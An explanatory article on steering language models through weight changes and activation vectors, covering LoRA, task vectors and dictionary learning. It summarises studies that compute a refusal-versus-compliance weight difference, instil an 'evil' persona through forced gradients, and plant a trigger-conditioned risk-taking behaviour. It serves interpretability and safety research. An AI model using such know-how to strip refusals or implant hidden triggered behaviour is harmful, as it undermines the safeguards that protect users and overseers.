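# Steering Language Models Through Their Weights With Learned Feature Directions

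## What does it mean to steer a language model by changing its weights?

Steering a language model means shifting its behaviour by adding a chosen vector, a list of numbers, to the numbers inside the model. Most published methods add the vector while the model is running and leave the stored model unchanged. Weight steering adds it to the model's parameters, the stored numbers set by training, so the change affects every later prompt. The usual way to obtain the vector is to name a behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, and compute a direction for it. More recently, researchers have tried starting without a named behaviour. They break training gradients, weights or activations into recurring parts, add one of the parts to the parameters, and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

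### Tokens, activations and weights

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes as a chain of additions. The model looks up a vector for each token, and each layer adds two updates to that vector. An attention block computes one update from the vectors at the current and earlier positions, which is how information passes between tokens. A feed-forward block computes the other from the vector at the current position alone. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into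 next-token probabilities.

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds to the sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector added halfway through the model reaches all the later layers. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene.

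An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. It depends on the text, and the model computes it afresh on every run. A weight is a stored number that is the same for every text. Both appear in the basic step that a transformer repeats many times over:

$$h_{\text{out}} = W h_{\text{in}} + b$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are activations, $W$ is a matrix of weights, and $b$ is a bias, a stored vector that the step adds regardless of the input. "Parameters" covers both $W$ and $b$, though in practice people call them both "weights".

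### Loss, gradients and LoRA

Training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The loss on a document is the average over its tokens.

The gradient of that loss has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if only that parameter increased slightly. If the entry is 0.3, raising the parameter by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.003. To reduce the loss, a training step moves each parameter against its gradient entry. The gradient is useful for steering because, with one entry per parameter, it is also a direction in which the parameters can move. Each training document has its own gradient, and *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) builds on the observation that documents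 which call for similar computations tend to have similar gradients.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Since a full model may have billions of parameters, many researchers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original matrix $W$ and learns only a correction to it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the correction as a product of two thin matrices:

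$$W \leftarrow W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The rank $r$ is small. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix holds 16 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 8 hold 64,000 between them. This makes gradients short enough to store and compare by the thousand. However, doubling a vector added to the entries of $A$ and $B$ does not exactly double the change in the model's weights, because the product $BA$ changes by one part proportional to the vector's size and another proportional to its square.

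### The two additions

Activation steering changes the residual stream at a chosen layer during the run:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is the steering vector, and the strength $\alpha$ is the number that multiplies it. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour, a negative one suppresses it, and the model's weights stay as they were, in the definition that *EasySteer* (2025) gives. Weight steering has the same shape one level down:

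$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \, \Delta$$

Now $\theta$ is a list of all the trainable parameters, and the parameter vector $\Delta$ is a list of the same length. A steering vector for one layer has a few thousand entries, while a parameter vector has millions, or billions if it covers the whole model.

The simplest way to get a parameter vector is to subtract one saved model from another. *Editing models with task arithmetic* defines a "task vector" as the weights after fine-tuning on a task minus the weights before. With $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the fine-tuned model, with $\alpha = 0$ it gives the original, and with a negative $\alpha$ it gives a model pushed away from the task. Any value other than 0 or 1 gives a model that nobody trained, and experiments are needed to tell whether it behaves sensibly.

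Strengths from different methods are not comparable, because the effect of $\alpha = 2$ depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) avoids this problem by stating the strength as a percentage. A setting of 30% is meant to move the probability of an answer 30% of the way from its starting value to 1. The gradient of the output with respect to $\alpha$ guides the choice of multiplier.

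Activation steering needs extra code that intervenes during every generation. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, avoid that recurring overhead by moving the intervention into the weights, which produces an ordinary saved model. With activation steering, however, an operator can switch the vector on for some requests and off for others, or attach a condition to it. The two methods overlap, because adding a constant vector to an activation has the same effect as changing a bias.

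### Dictionary learning with three vectors

A fine-tuning set of thousands of documents yields thousands of gradients, and a corpus yields millions of activations. Dictionary learning looks for a shared stock of vectors, called atoms, from which one can rebuild each item using only a few of them:

$$x_i \approx \sum_j c_{ij} \, d_j$$

The $d_j$ are the atoms and the $c_{ij}$ are coefficients, most of them zero. A computer searches for atoms and coefficients together, trading the error of the reconstruction against a penalty on the size of the coefficients. (The atoms have a fixed length, since otherwise the search could dodge the penalty by making the atoms long and the coefficients tiny.)

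The vectors (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 3) and (1, 2, 3) can be built from two atoms, a = (1, 0, 1) and b = (0, 1, 1). The first vector is 2a, the second is 3b and the third is a + 2b, which makes four nonzero coefficients in all. The atoms p = (1, 1, 2) and q = (1, −1, 0) also rebuild the three vectors exactly, as p + q, 1.5p − 1.5q and 1.5p − 0.5q. This takes six nonzero coefficients because every vector uses both atoms. The two dictionaries are equally accurate, so choosing between them requires a preference for fewer nonzero coefficients, which favors a and b.

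Three vectors are too few to determine the dictionary uniquely. Using (2, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 3) themselves as atoms also takes four coefficients. Having thousands of vectors tends to break such ties, as does forbidding negative coefficients, since this alternative dictionary needs one. Even then, the procedure guarantees only a compact description. Whether an atom corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as arithmetic or politeness, depends on the data, and someone has to check each atom.

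A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that does the same job. Its encoder computes all the coefficients for a vector in one pass, setting most of them to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining coefficient by a learned column of numbers and adds up the results, so the decoder's columns are the atoms. Researchers usually train SAEs on activations and call the learned parts "features". *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a variant closer to the toy case, with steering vectors as the inputs. That SAE has very few columns and no decoder bias, so it reconstructs each steering vector strictly as a weighted sum of columns.

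### Where a direction comes from and where it goes

Discussions of steering often conflate the choice of how to obtain a direction with the choice of what to add it to. There are three main ways to obtain a direction.

A contrastive pair is two sets of texts, one showing a behaviour and one lacking it. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the pair can be as small as two prompts, one expressing love and one expressing hate. The difference between their activations at a layer is the steering vector. Later methods average over many pairs, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) recounts. The difference can also be taken between weights. Kasliwal and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a model to refuse harmful prompts and another to comply with them. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's and add a multiple of the difference to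 the original model. They change only a selected part of the network, under 5% of its parameters.

A measurement function is a formula, written by a person, that scores how strongly the model shows a behaviour. The gradient of the score gives a direction. A typical formula, which *Steering by Influence* (2026) cites from earlier work, is $\phi(\theta) = \log p(y \mid x; \theta)$, the log-probability of a completion $y$ that reveals the behaviour after a neutral prompt $x$. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) scores text with a list of topic words or a small classifier and uses the gradient to change the model's activations during generation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) changes the weights instead. It starts from a fact that the model should state, such as a new location for a landmark, and searches for a vector that makes the model predict it. A rank-one edit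 then changes one weight matrix so that it produces this vector when the landmark comes up.

Finally, a direction can be an atom or feature learned through dictionary learning. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* adds a risk-related SAE feature to the residual stream and keeps all weights fixed. Rosser applies dictionary learning to training gradients and adds the resulting atoms to the weights.

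| Source of the direction | Added to activations | Added to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pair | *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*: a "love" prompt minus a "hate" prompt | Kasliwal and colleagues: a refusing copy of the model minus a complying copy |
| Measurement function | *Plug and Play Language Models*: the gradient of a topic or sentiment score | *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*: a search for a vector that yields a new fact, then a rank-one edit |
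| Learned decomposition | *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*: an SAE feature for risk | Rosser: a direction common to the gradients of many documents |

The columns are not fully separate. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary contrastive vector in activations and turns it into rank-one edits of individual attention heads and neurons. Its derivation works for a steering vector from any source, which is good evidence that the two choices are independent. *CANS* (2026) falls between the columns. It uses the gradient of a behaviour score to set how much to turn each neuron up or down, and one could apply that rescaling during the run or store it once in the weights that the neuron feeds.

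The boundaries between the rows are also blurry. Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, take sentences in which a name determines the pronoun, blank out the pronoun, and compute one gradient for "she" as the answer and another for "he". They then train a small network to compress a gradient to a single number and predict the difference between the two gradients from it. The direction they add to the weights is learned, but the method belongs in the first row because a person chose gender as the contrast before training. The third row is for methods where nobody specifies the behaviour in advance.

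### Why look for directions that nobody specified

A developer can write a contrastive pair only for a behaviour they already have in mind. If they worry about refusals, they will collect refusing and complying answers and get a refusal direction. Those pairs would not show that the same fine-tuning data had also taught the model to answer everything in bulleted lists. A measurement function has the same limitation, since someone has to choose what its formula scores. This matters in practice because, as Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021, the makers and users of a large model were still discovering capabilities in it, some of them harmful, even years after its training. Rosser gives this as a main reason for decomposing gradients without labels.

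Naming the behaviour does not guarantee a direction that represents only that behaviour either. The two sides of a pair often differ in length, syntax, answer format or framing as well as in the intended concept, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the computed direction may capture those differences instead. *VIAS* (2026) describes pairs for different values that produce nearly the same vector, in which case reweighting the vectors cannot separate the values. A learned decomposition avoids the flaws of hand-written pairs, but it picks up any accidental regularities in the training data.

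Like dictionary learning, the forum post *power steering behavior steering via layer to layer jacobian* searches for directions without a target. It computes activation directions from the Jacobian between two layers, a table of how much a small change in each number in the earlier layer changes each number in the later one. Steering effects are easiest to find on prompts where the model is choosing between courses of action, but the directions can also bring out latent behaviours.

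Drechsel and Herbold object to this approach for SAEs. Their first objection is that one has to learn many features and test them for meaning, and may still not find the one wanted. For someone who wants to change one known behaviour, that is a strong argument for naming it instead of searching for it. Their second objection is that an SAE describes activations, so its features can steer a model only while it runs and give no direct way to change its weights. Decomposing gradients or weights avoids the second problem, because the resulting parts are already directions in parameter space. The first problem remains, because an atom comes without a label. Someone still has to read the documents behind it, guess what it does, and add it to the model to test the guess.

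## When is a change of weights the same as a change of activations?

In one special case, activation steering and weight steering give exactly the same model. More often, a change of weights shifts the activations by different amounts for different texts. Whether adding a fixed vector to the activations can replace the weight change then depends on how much the shift varies.

### A constant shift is a bias

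Take one linear step of a transformer, $Wh + b$, and suppose an operator adds $\alpha v$ to its output for every token. Moving the brackets gives

$$(Wh + b) + \alpha v = Wh + (b + \alpha v)$$

The left side is activation steering, and the right side is an unsteered model whose stored bias is $b + \alpha v$. The two sides are equal for every input and every strength, so no test of the model's outputs could distinguish them.

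The equality holds only if the vector is added at every token with the same strength. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) add some of their vectors only at the tokens of a codename, whereas a bias is added at every token. The model also needs a bias to change, and many current models have none in the relevant places. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the feed-forward block of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models as three matrices with no bias. A developer can add a bias that starts at zero, but this changes the model's architecture as well as its weights.

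Adding a constant vector to the output of a feed-forward block usually has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream after the block, because the stream is a sum. Gemma 3 is an exception because it normalises the block's output before adding it to the stream, so a vector added before that step is rescaled by an amount that depends on the input.

### A changed matrix shifts different inputs differently

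Changing the matrix instead of the bias gives

$$(W + \Delta W)h + b = (Wh + b) + \Delta W h$$

The shift is now $\Delta W h$, which depends on the input. The simplest case is a rank-one edit, $\Delta W = v k^\top$, for which the shift is $v$ multiplied by the inner product $k \cdot h$. (To compute an inner product, multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results.) With $v = (2, 0)$ and $k = (0, 1)$, the edit reads off the second entry of the input and adds twice that number to the first entry of the output:

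| Input $h$ | $k \cdot h$ | Shift from the rank-one edit | Shift from the fixed vector $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The edit and the fixed vector agree only on the first input, and on the third they shift the activations in opposite directions. The fixed vector that best approximates the edit over the three inputs, measured by squared error, is the average of the three shifts, which is zero.

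The same edit looks quite different on the inputs (1, 0.9), (−4, 1) and (2, 1.1). It shifts them by (1.8, 0), (2, 0) and (2.2, 0), and the fixed vector (2, 0) is never off by more than a tenth. What matters is how much the inputs vary along $k$. For any matrix change, one can split the shift into a constant part and a varying part, where $\bar h$ is the average input:

$$\Delta W h = \Delta W \bar h + \Delta W (h - \bar h)$$

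A fixed vector can supply the first term but not the second. The LoRA correction $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-one edits, each pairing a column of $B$ with a row of $A$, so its shifts vary with the input and can span up to $r$ dimensions.

### Changes spread over many layers

A parameter vector usually changes matrices in every layer, so the shift in activations at a late layer includes the effects of all the earlier changes after several nonlinear steps. This shift has no simple formula, but the loss on a document has one when the strength is small.

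If $\alpha\Delta$ moves many parameters slightly, the separate effects given by their gradient entries add up:

$$L(\theta + \alpha\Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \alpha \, \langle \nabla L(\theta), \Delta \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product. For a gradient of (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and a direction of (1, 2, 0), the inner product is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so a strength of 0.05 should raise the loss by about 0.005. A direction that points against a document's gradient makes the document more probable, and a direction at right angles to the gradient leaves the document's probability roughly unchanged.

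The chain rule connects this formula to activations. Let $g_{\ell,t}$ be the gradient of the document's loss with respect to the output of matrix $\ell$ at token $t$. The gradient for the matrix itself is the sum over tokens of $g_{\ell,t} h_{\ell,t}^\top$, and therefore

$$\langle \nabla L(\theta), \Delta \rangle = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{t} \langle g_{\ell,t}, \, \Delta W_\ell h_{\ell,t} \rangle$$

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding slope for a fixed vector added at one layer as $\sum_t \langle g_t, v \rangle$. The only difference from the weight-change formula is that $v$ replaces $\Delta W h$. In the toy case, suppose the gradient at the output is (0.1, 0) for all three inputs in the table and the strength is 0.1. The rank-one edit then changes the loss by 0.02, 0 and −0.02, while the fixed vector changes it by 0.02 each time. The two can therefore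 have equal effects on one document and opposite effects on another.

The approximation leaves out a term proportional to $\alpha^2$ and to the curvature along the direction. Doubling the strength $\alpha$ doubles the predicted change but quadruples the omitted term. The approximation therefore fails at large strengths and in directions of high curvature. It also fails when the inner product is close to zero, because the omitted term then accounts for most of the actual change.

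Grant and colleagues' measurements include a clear failure of straight-line prediction for an activation vector. They added a vector for "evil" behaviour to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured its loss on texts showing that behaviour. The loss fell until the vector's strength reached 0.75, then climbed to 3.97 at a strength of 2, above the unsteered 3.70. A straight line drawn from the slope at zero would have predicted a further fall. Even an accurate prediction covers only the loss on a given text. When a model generates its own text, a small change in probability at one token can alter everything that follows.

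### Steering that depends on the input

Adila and colleagues ask under what conditions a change to activations can reproduce fine-tuning. Their analysis starts from the feed-forward block, which they call an MLP:

$$\text{GLU}(h) = W_d\, m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h$$

The matrices $W_g$ and $W_u$ each turn $h$ into a longer vector. The function $\phi$ is nonlinear, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $W_d$ brings the product $m$ back to the original length. To first order, a small change to the three matrices alters the output by

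$$(\Delta W_d)m + W_d\big[(\phi'(W_g h) \odot W_u h) \odot (\Delta W_g h) + \phi(W_g h) \odot (\Delta W_u h)\big]$$

A small change $\Delta h$ to the block's input gives the same expression in square brackets, with $W_g \Delta h$ and $W_u \Delta h$ in place of $\Delta W_g h$ and $\Delta W_u h$, but no term corresponding to $(\Delta W_d)m$. Steering before the block (pre-MLP) therefore has no direct counterpart to changes in $W_d$, while steering at the block's output (post-MLP) can add that term directly. This argument concerns only the form of the two expressions. The $\Delta h$ needed to make them agree differs from input to input, and a simple rule may not be able to produce it.

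Their third location, post-block, comes after the feed-forward output has rejoined the residual stream. For a fixed vector it usually makes no difference which side of that addition one chooses. Adila and colleagues mainly use adapters, however, which are small trained functions that compute the shift from the activation at their location:

$$h \leftarrow h + W_2\, \phi(W_1 h)$$

Here $W_1$ reduces the activation to $r$ numbers and $W_2$ expands them again. A post-MLP adapter computes its shift from the feed-forward output alone, while a post-block adapter also uses what attention and earlier layers contributed. In a Llama 3.2 model, the feed-forward output was only 40–70% as large as the block's total output, so the post-MLP adapter lacks much of the information available to the post-block adapter.

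If $W_d$ were zero, the feed-forward output would be zero for every input, so a post-MLP adapter could add only a constant, while a post-block adapter could still vary its output with the text. A linear post-block adapter can exactly reproduce a linear post-MLP adapter if the feed-forward outputs and the rest of the stream occupy separate subspaces. Otherwise there is an error, which is small if the feed-forward block maps similar inputs to similar outputs and dissimilar inputs to dissimilar outputs. Post-block steering is therefore strictly more expressive in special cases and only approximately so in others.

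Even post-block steering differs from fine-tuning. For example, a block that takes one number $x$ and outputs $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, maps 1 to 2 and −1 to −1. Suppose the desired outputs are 3 and −2.

- Fine-tuning the block's output weight gives $x + a\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, which still maps −1 to −1 whatever $a$ is. The $x$ term travels around the block and has no weight to adjust.
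- Linear steering after the block multiplies the whole output by some $\beta$. The first target requires $\beta = 1.5$ and the second requires $\beta = 2$.
- A fixed vector adds the same number to both outputs, but the first has to rise by 1 and the second has to fall by 1.
- Using $a = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$ together hits both targets.

### How close steering came to fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues fine-tuned four models on six benchmarks: yes/no questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, science questions, two sets of mathematics problems, and nested list expressions to evaluate (ListOps). They placed a linear adapter after every block and averaged accuracy over five runs. At rank 8, the adapters had 0.04% as many parameters as the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter models. Their average accuracy was 0.2 points below full fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, 0.7 below on Gemma-3-1B and 0.9 below on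 Qwen 3 4B. ReFT, an earlier method that also adds a low-rank linear function to activations, was 6.5, 10.9 and 4.7 points below full fine-tuning on the same three models.

The results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the method is consistently better than LoRA. LoRA did worse on the two smallest models, but on Qwen 3 4B it beat full fine-tuning by 0.8 points and the adapters by 1.7.

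A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to fixed vectors. It compares one fixed vector per layer with a rank-one adapter per layer, whose shift is $v(k \cdot h)$ as in the toy example. The only difference is whether the shift depends on the input. The numbers are average accuracy in points relative to full fine-tuning, with LoRA for reference, though LoRA trains about a hundred times as many parameters:

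| Model | Fixed vector | Rank-one adapter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.1 |

Letting the shift depend on the input helped three of the four models. The clearest case is Gemma on yes/no questions, where the fixed vector scored 74.2%, the rank-one adapter 83.1% and full fine-tuning 83.3%. On ListOps with Qwen, full fine-tuning reached 77.1%, but the fixed vector reached only 65.3% and the rank-one adapter 63.6%. The rank-8 adapter reached 74.0%, so this task seems to need shifts in several directions.

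The approach also worked outside these benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems raised a small Qwen-based model's score from 10.2% to 84.3% with linear adapters and to 81.5% with LoRA. A judge preferred the answers of instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4 Turbo's in 11.0% of comparisons when the model was trained with a linear adapter, 11.5% with full fine-tuning and 10.5% with the better of two LoRA settings. The standard errors are about half a point, so these differences are too small to show which method is better.

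Adila and colleagues also trained LoRA and adapters together. Without a constraint, the two learned largely the same output directions, because the same errors drive both early in training. To prevent this, they forced the adapter's output to be at right angles to LoRA's. The theory predicts that the combination can do more than either part. But the constrained version beat the best separate method in four of nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and lost in another four.

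All these results are for accuracy, and two models can score equally while giving different answers. The experiments show that steering can learn many tasks about as well as fine-tuning, but not that it produces the same activations. The adapters were also placed at every layer, so it is hard to say how much of the gain over earlier methods came from the post-block location.

### Training against a steering vector

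Fine-tuning moves weights, but its effect on activations has a definite structure. For a single linear map and a learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent shifts the output at token $t$ by

$$\Delta W h_t = -\eta \sum_{s} g_s \, (h_s \cdot h_t)$$

Each token $s$ in the training text contributes a rank-one edit, with $v = -\eta g_s$ and $k = h_s$. The edit from one token changes the output at another in proportion to the inner product of their inputs. Grant and colleagues derive a general version for a whole transformer, where the effect also depends on how the layers below respond to changes in their weights. When they took one training step, the activations moved roughly, but not exactly, in the direction that would lower the loss.

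They then tested how much of a learned trait lies along one steering vector, the average activation on "evil" responses minus the average on harmless ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA for one epoch (one pass through the data), altering the gradient at the output of all 28 layers. One condition removed the gradient's component along the vector. Two others kept the component's size but forced its sign, so that the gradient at every token pushed the activations either towards the trait or away from it. A language model rated how evil each trained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

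| Gradient component along the vector | Trained on evil data | Trained on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| Forced away from the trait | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Forced towards the trait | 96.1 | 97.7 |

The same manipulations along a random direction left the score on evil data between 90 and 92. The sign of this component can therefore determine whether the model acquires the trait, and forcing it produced an evil model from data without evil content. Removing the component, however, made almost no difference. Fine-tuning can change the weights in other ways that lead to the same behaviour, and a steering vector that can produce a trait need not describe how training produced it. However, the removal applies only to the training signal, so changes in earlier layers could still become movement along the vector after later layers process them.

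Forcing the sign is also much cruder than ordinary training. In ordinary training, some tokens push one way along the vector and some the other, as in the toy case, so the pushes partly cancel. With a forced sign, they all go the same way and add up. In the model that Grant and colleagues pushed towards the trait on evil data, a second score, which measures whether answers are well formed, fell from 89 to 31. When they forced activations away from the trait for three epochs, the average position along the vector went from −23 to −860 and the model produced only incoherent text.

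Their study also covers preventative steering, in which the trainer adds the evil vector to the activations during fine-tuning and then removes it. If a fixed vector can replace part of a weight change, the weights should need to change less when the vector is present during training. After three epochs the score was 33 with the vector and 92 without it, while a random vector of the same length barely helped. Substitution cannot be the whole explanation, though, because at this strength the vector raised the loss on the evil data. It added more of the trait than was needed to fit the data, so training pushed the weights the other way. Once the vector was removed, the model's activations were further from the trait than before fine-tuning.

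### When a fixed vector is enough

Fine-tuning sometimes comes close to the constant case even when it isn't designed to. Wang and colleagues studied out-of-context reasoning, where a model applies facts scattered through its training data to a new kind of question. For example, a model trained on distances between "City 12345" and other cities may later be able to name the city. They fine-tuned one layer of Gemma 3 12B with rank-64 LoRA and recorded the shift that LoRA caused at 40 tokens, half from training data and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of shifts lay along the same line, even though rank-64 LoRA allows shifts in 64 independent directions.

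The correction is therefore close to a rank-one edit, but not necessarily to a constant, because the comparison ignored the sign and size of each shift. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced LoRA with a fixed vector along that line, scaled to the average size of the shifts. On a task of learning an unnamed mathematical function, the replacement matched LoRA at early layers, though its results varied more and it generalised less well overall. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on three of the four tasks. In two of those tasks, they added the vector only at codename tokens, so the edit depended on the token in a way that a bias cannot.

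The remaining task shows that a constant shift does not always mean constant behaviour. The model had to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and play safe otherwise. One vector, always added at the last token, achieved this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Wang and colleagues' tentative explanation is that the vector changes which earlier tokens attention draws on, so that it picks up the trigger when there is one. The effect disappeared when they restored the original attention queries, the vectors that govern this choice, in every layer. (Neither LoRA nor the vector taught the model to report that it had a trigger, which was the actual test of out-of-context reasoning.)

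Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it usually changes all the weights. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trained one vector per layer and froze everything else. On school mathematics problems, full training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 66.0% to 87.2%, and the vectors reached the same score. Full training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 29.3% to 86.5%, while the vectors reached 79.9% and a rank-4 LoRA reached 85.4%. Some of these gains may come from learning the answer format, since an answer counted only if the model put it in a prescribed box, and a constant vector could plausibly teach that. A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), found that the last layer's vector acts mainly on the first generated word, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely.

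Adding a fixed vector to the activations can replace a weight change exactly if the change is to a bias, and approximately if the change shifts the activations by similar amounts in one direction across the relevant texts. Changes that make a model adopt an answer format or lean towards a general concept can be of this kind. A fixed vector cannot reproduce shifts that reverse between inputs or point in several independent directions, although later layers may sometimes turn a constant shift into the right conditional behaviour. To test a given weight direction, one can compute the shifts it causes on a varied set of texts and compare their average with their spread.

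## How is a direction computed for a behaviour chosen in advance?

A developer can compute a direction for a chosen behaviour from example texts, from fine-tuned copies of the model, or from a formula that scores the behaviour. The formula method uses curvature, because many different steps raise the score and some disturb the rest of the model far more than others.

### Averages over contrastive pairs

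For activations, the usual direction is a difference between two averages:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_\ell(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x)$$

The set $P$ holds texts that show the behaviour and $N$ holds texts that lack it. The term $h_\ell(x)$ is the layer-$\ell$ activation for text $x$, taken at the last token or averaged over all tokens.

Averaging cancels differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but not differences that always go the same way. Suppose the first number in an activation responds to politeness and the second to length, and a developer writes three pairs of replies, each with one polite reply and one blunt one. If the polite reply is always longer, the differences might be (1, 2), (1.2, 1.8) and (0.8, 2.2). Their average is (1, 2), which is mainly a direction for length. If the polite reply is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter,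 the differences might be (1, 2), (1.2, −1.9) and (0.8, −0.1), and their average is (1, 0). Collecting more pairs helps average out random differences in length, but it doesn't help if the polite reply is always longer.

*AutoLexSteer* tries to prevent this contamination when the pairs are written. Its vectors steer a model from one word towards a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". Each side of a pair is a list of clues for a guessing game. Both lists contain "money" and "finance", but one adds "teller" and "account" while the other adds "bonds" and "reserve". GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters cut them to about 130:

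- The first filter drops pairs that give the answer away or whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o then checks that the clues fit and that the two sides are balanced.
- A linear classifier has to be able to tell the two sides apart from the model's activations.
- The last filter merges near-duplicates.

On Llama-3.1-8B, a judge scored the steered completions from 0 (no movement towards the target word) to 2 (a clear shift). The average was 0.66 on sentences that would normally lead to the source word and 0.18 on unrelated sentences. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose by only 0.08 on the unrelated sentences. A simpler vector, the difference between the two words' input embeddings, raised perplexity by 1.42 and steered less well. This doesn't show that the filters caused the difference, because the embedding vector comes from a different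 layer and uses no pairs. *AutoLexSteer* starts from the contamination problem and does not measure it with this comparison.

Even clean pairs may not give a working direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports this failure for a model's tendency to give way when a user pushes back. It also describes earlier work by Genadi and colleagues, who could separate sycophantic responses from others in several kinds of activation. Steering with the directions that separated them failed in the residual stream and worked only in a few attention heads in the middle layers. A classifier's success at separating two sets of texts is therefore weak evidence that adding its direction will change the model's behaviour.

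### Differences between fine-tuned weights

The same subtraction works on weights. *Editing models with task arithmetic*, which made the approach well known in 2022, subtracts a model's pretrained weights from its fine-tuned weights to get a task vector, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. A developer can add or negate one task vector, add several to get a model that does several tasks, or combine them into analogies. The vector can be added to any model with the same architecture, though it may not have the intended effect.

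A task vector is closely related to a gradient. If fine-tuning on task $t$ consists of one step over the whole dataset with learning rate $\eta$, then $\tau_t = -\eta \nabla L_t(\theta)$. Adding several such vectors at strength $\alpha$ gives

$$\theta + \alpha\sum_t \tau_t = \theta - \alpha\eta\sum_t \nabla L_t(\theta)$$

which is exactly one step of training on all the tasks together. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) extends the comparison to several passes over the data, and *Model Merging* (2026) puts the resulting error at order $\eta^2$. The error arises because the separately trained models move apart after the first step, so each computes its next gradient at a different place. On several vision benchmarks, the gradient of the first pass dominated the whole fine-tuning path. Practical fine-tuning takes many small-batch steps even in one pass, so there the equality is only approximate.

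Training to convergence gives a different formula. If the loss is roughly quadratic, with gradient $g$ and second-derivative matrix $H$ at the start, the task vector $\tau$ that reaches the lowest point satisfies $g + H\tau = 0$, so $\tau = -H^{-1}g$. Because the gradient is divided by the curvature, fine-tuning moves farther, for a given gradient, along directions where the loss curves less.

Early results on adding task vectors were encouraging, but they came from image classifiers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews them critically. Adding two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialised models' performance, and adding all eight kept 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for one model trained on the eight tasks jointly. The original explanation, that the vectors lie almost at right angles to one another, was speculation. Using evidence from vision-language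 models, *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) instead identifies "weight disentanglement" as the crucial condition, meaning that each vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs.

For language models, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measure how far two task vectors depart from simple addition. They run the model with vector $a$ alone, with $b$ alone and with neither, and use the logits (the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities) to predict the combination:

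$$\ell_{\text{add}} = \ell_a + \ell_b - \ell_0$$

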